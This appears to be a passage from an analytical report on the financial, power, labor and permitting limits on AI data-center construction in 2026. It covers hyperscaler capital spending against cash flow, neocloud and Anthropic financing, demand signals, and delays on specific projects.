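In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, slightly more than their operating cash flow of $542.9 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*). That had not happened before in records going back to 2011. The table shows third-quarter figures from Ehsan, Wallstreetcn and Yicai. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending.

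| July–September 2026 ($ billion) | Capital spending | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.9 | 42.4 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 42.3 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 32.8 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 39.4 | 58.0 | 18.6 |

Epoch AI had predicted that the five companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, because from 2023 to early 2026 spending grew about 70% a year and cash flow 23%. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative about three quarters earlier than its own trend implied, and Meta's about a year earlier. Alphabet's negative quarter overstates the effect of data centers, because the company also had to pay a $5.2 billion EU fine and build up stocks of the AI systems it sells.

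If both growth rates held for another year, the companies would have to find far more money elsewhere. Starting from their 2026 figures at an annual rate:

Capital spending: $743 billion × 1.70 ≈ $1,260 billion
Operating cash flow: $724 billion × 1.23 ≈ $890 billion
Shortfall: about $370 billion

They can probably raise that much as long as investors are willing. Alphabet raised about $41 billion from debt and share sales in the third quarter. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, and Meta had over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. The five have also nearly stopped buying back shares. But Yicai reports that S&P Global Ratings expects six of the largest companies to have negative cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until about 2029, so they would depend on investors for several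 years.

None of this has slowed the plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta so far. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027.

Microsoft provides the clearest test because it had money it could not spend. It had forecast more than $50 billion of capital spending for the quarter, including leases, but spent $45.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Fitzgerald reports that it then cut its plan for the year by $5 billion because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries". At $38 billion per gigawatt, $5 billion would pay for about 130 MW of fully equipped capacity. More money would not have helped Microsoft that quarter, but the company did not say whether its suppliers were short of power, equipment or money.

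### Capital: neoclouds and AI companies

Many of those suppliers are neoclouds, which find it much harder to raise money. iNews24 reported that CoreWeave's shares fell 23.6% in one week in October and that some of its bonds were trading at distressed prices. SB Energy, which is building OpenAI's campuses in Milam County and southern Ohio, postponed or suspended plans to go public, as did Firmus, an Australian company backed by Nvidia. Some executives expect only seven to ten of today's hundreds of neoclouds to survive.

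In an article about a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information describes capital, rather than computing, as the primary bottleneck in the AI build-out. Neocloud executives are likely to see it that way because their companies have to borrow for nearly everything. Their experience is weaker evidence of what limits Microsoft.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, using Anthropic as a test case. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the program. About $15.2 billion of it pays for five data-center sites with 1.43 GW of IT power, which Fluidstack will lease for Anthropic. The other $34.5 billion buys more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips.

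| Debt for Anthropic's chips | Interest rate | Does Broadcom cover losses? |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

A separate company borrows money to buy the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and it then covers what the first two groups of lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The third group lent $4.5 billion without that protection, so some investors are willing to lend against Anthropic's own payments. Google supports the data-center leases in a similar way. Lenders release the chip money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so in this case the financing is in place before the chips are delivered.

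The case study is good evidence that a fast-growing AI company with strong backers can borrow, but it doesn't show whether neoclouds without such backers can. Broadcom's guarantee covers 87% of the chip debt, and a fall in AI demand would hurt Broadcom and Google while making Anthropic more likely to default. Epoch AI published the study in August, before AI shares fell that autumn.

A higher interest rate matters less than whether a builder can borrow at all. The yearly payments on a gigawatt's servers and networks, repaid over five years, would be:

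At 5.75%: $6.1 billion
At 8.5%: $6.6 billion
At 14%, an illustrative rate for a distressed borrower: $7.6 billion

Going from the lowest rate to the highest raises the cost by about a quarter. A builder with a signed tenant might be able to pass that increase on to the tenant when computing is scarce, but, like Nscale in West Virginia, it can't start building without a loan.

### Demand

Weak demand does not seem to be the limit, since rental prices for computing mostly rose in 2026 and customers were waiting for capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages because the company lacked server capacity. In July, Jassy said Amazon would not meet all its demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027 either.

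Revenue has grown quickly as well. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's business grew 70% from the second quarter to the third (Reuters, *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*, 2026). Amazon (2026) reported 39.3% annual growth in cloud sales, its fastest in nearly five years. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled, partly because Google began selling its own AI chips.

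Orders for later years are weaker evidence of demand. Amazon's cloud business has a backlog of $578 billion, about three years of sales at the current rate. Part of the industry's backlog comes from AI companies such as OpenAI that still need investors' money to pay for their orders. If those investors withdrew, demand and the supply of capital would shrink together, and it would be hard to tell which had fallen first.

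Uncertainty about demand can limit construction even when current demand is strong. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to very different outcomes one or two years later, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). Buying too much could ruin a company that has to order capacity that far ahead. The company may sensibly order less than it expects to need, and then run short if growth is strong.

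### Skilled labor and local permission

Labor shortages seem to raise costs more often than they stop projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that companies have paid inflated wages and provided housing for workers in Abilene, and now use more factory-built parts to reduce on-site work.

Local permission matters more for projects that have not started. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills to pause data-center construction, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found that most of these bills covered places where little construction was planned. The November 3 elections were more worrying for builders, because candidates who favored pauses or stricter conditions won in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, where OpenAI has large projects.

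The next day, OpenAI executives discussed revising the company's expectations for its 2027 capacity, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). The report relied on one person familiar with the discussions, and OpenAI announced no cuts or delays. Two days after the discussions, Friar said the company would press ahead. OpenAI also promised to stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials and to pay the full energy costs of the campuses it owns.

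New state policies would have to take effect quickly to change much in 2027. The Georgia and Ohio campuses are not due to open until 2028, and the Texas sites that could open in 2027 are already under construction. The election could still affect them by slowing grid approvals, and it is a bigger risk for campuses that still need permits. Nvidia has responded by turning toward refitting small existing sites, according to *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies* (Hess, 2026). These sites avoid some of the local opposition and may already have a grid connection.

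### What held up each project

| Project | What would have helped soonest | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, third and fourth buildings | Faster fitting-out | 2–3 months |
| Vineland, first 50 MW | Cooling equipment and faster testing | 4–5 months |
| Denton | Faster construction | 6 months |
| Project Jupiter | An air permit, then a power plant and gas | Probably a year |
| Santa Clara | Grid equipment, and perhaps a tenant | About 4 years |
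| Nscale, Loughton | Grid power | Until the 2030s |
| Nscale, West Virginia | Financing | Unknown |
| Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia | Export licenses for chips | 6 months to the first large approvals |
| EU gigafactories | Budget decisions by governments | Over 2 years to choose builders |
| Microsoft's 2025 leases | Nothing, since Microsoft no longer wanted the space | Not applicable |

Construction problems delayed projects by months, while a lack of power delayed them by a year or more. This difference is the best reason to treat power as the main limit on large campuses. However, these projects are not a random sample, because several are well known only because something went wrong, and hyperscalers that secure power early rarely make the news.

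The difference also affects which delays a builder can still fix. A company with power can hire more crews or pay for faster delivery of chillers. A transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive around May 2029 on average, and a new gas turbine would arrive in late 2032. The builder of a campus due in 2028 therefore needs to have already ordered this equipment, found used or imported equipment, or found another source of power.
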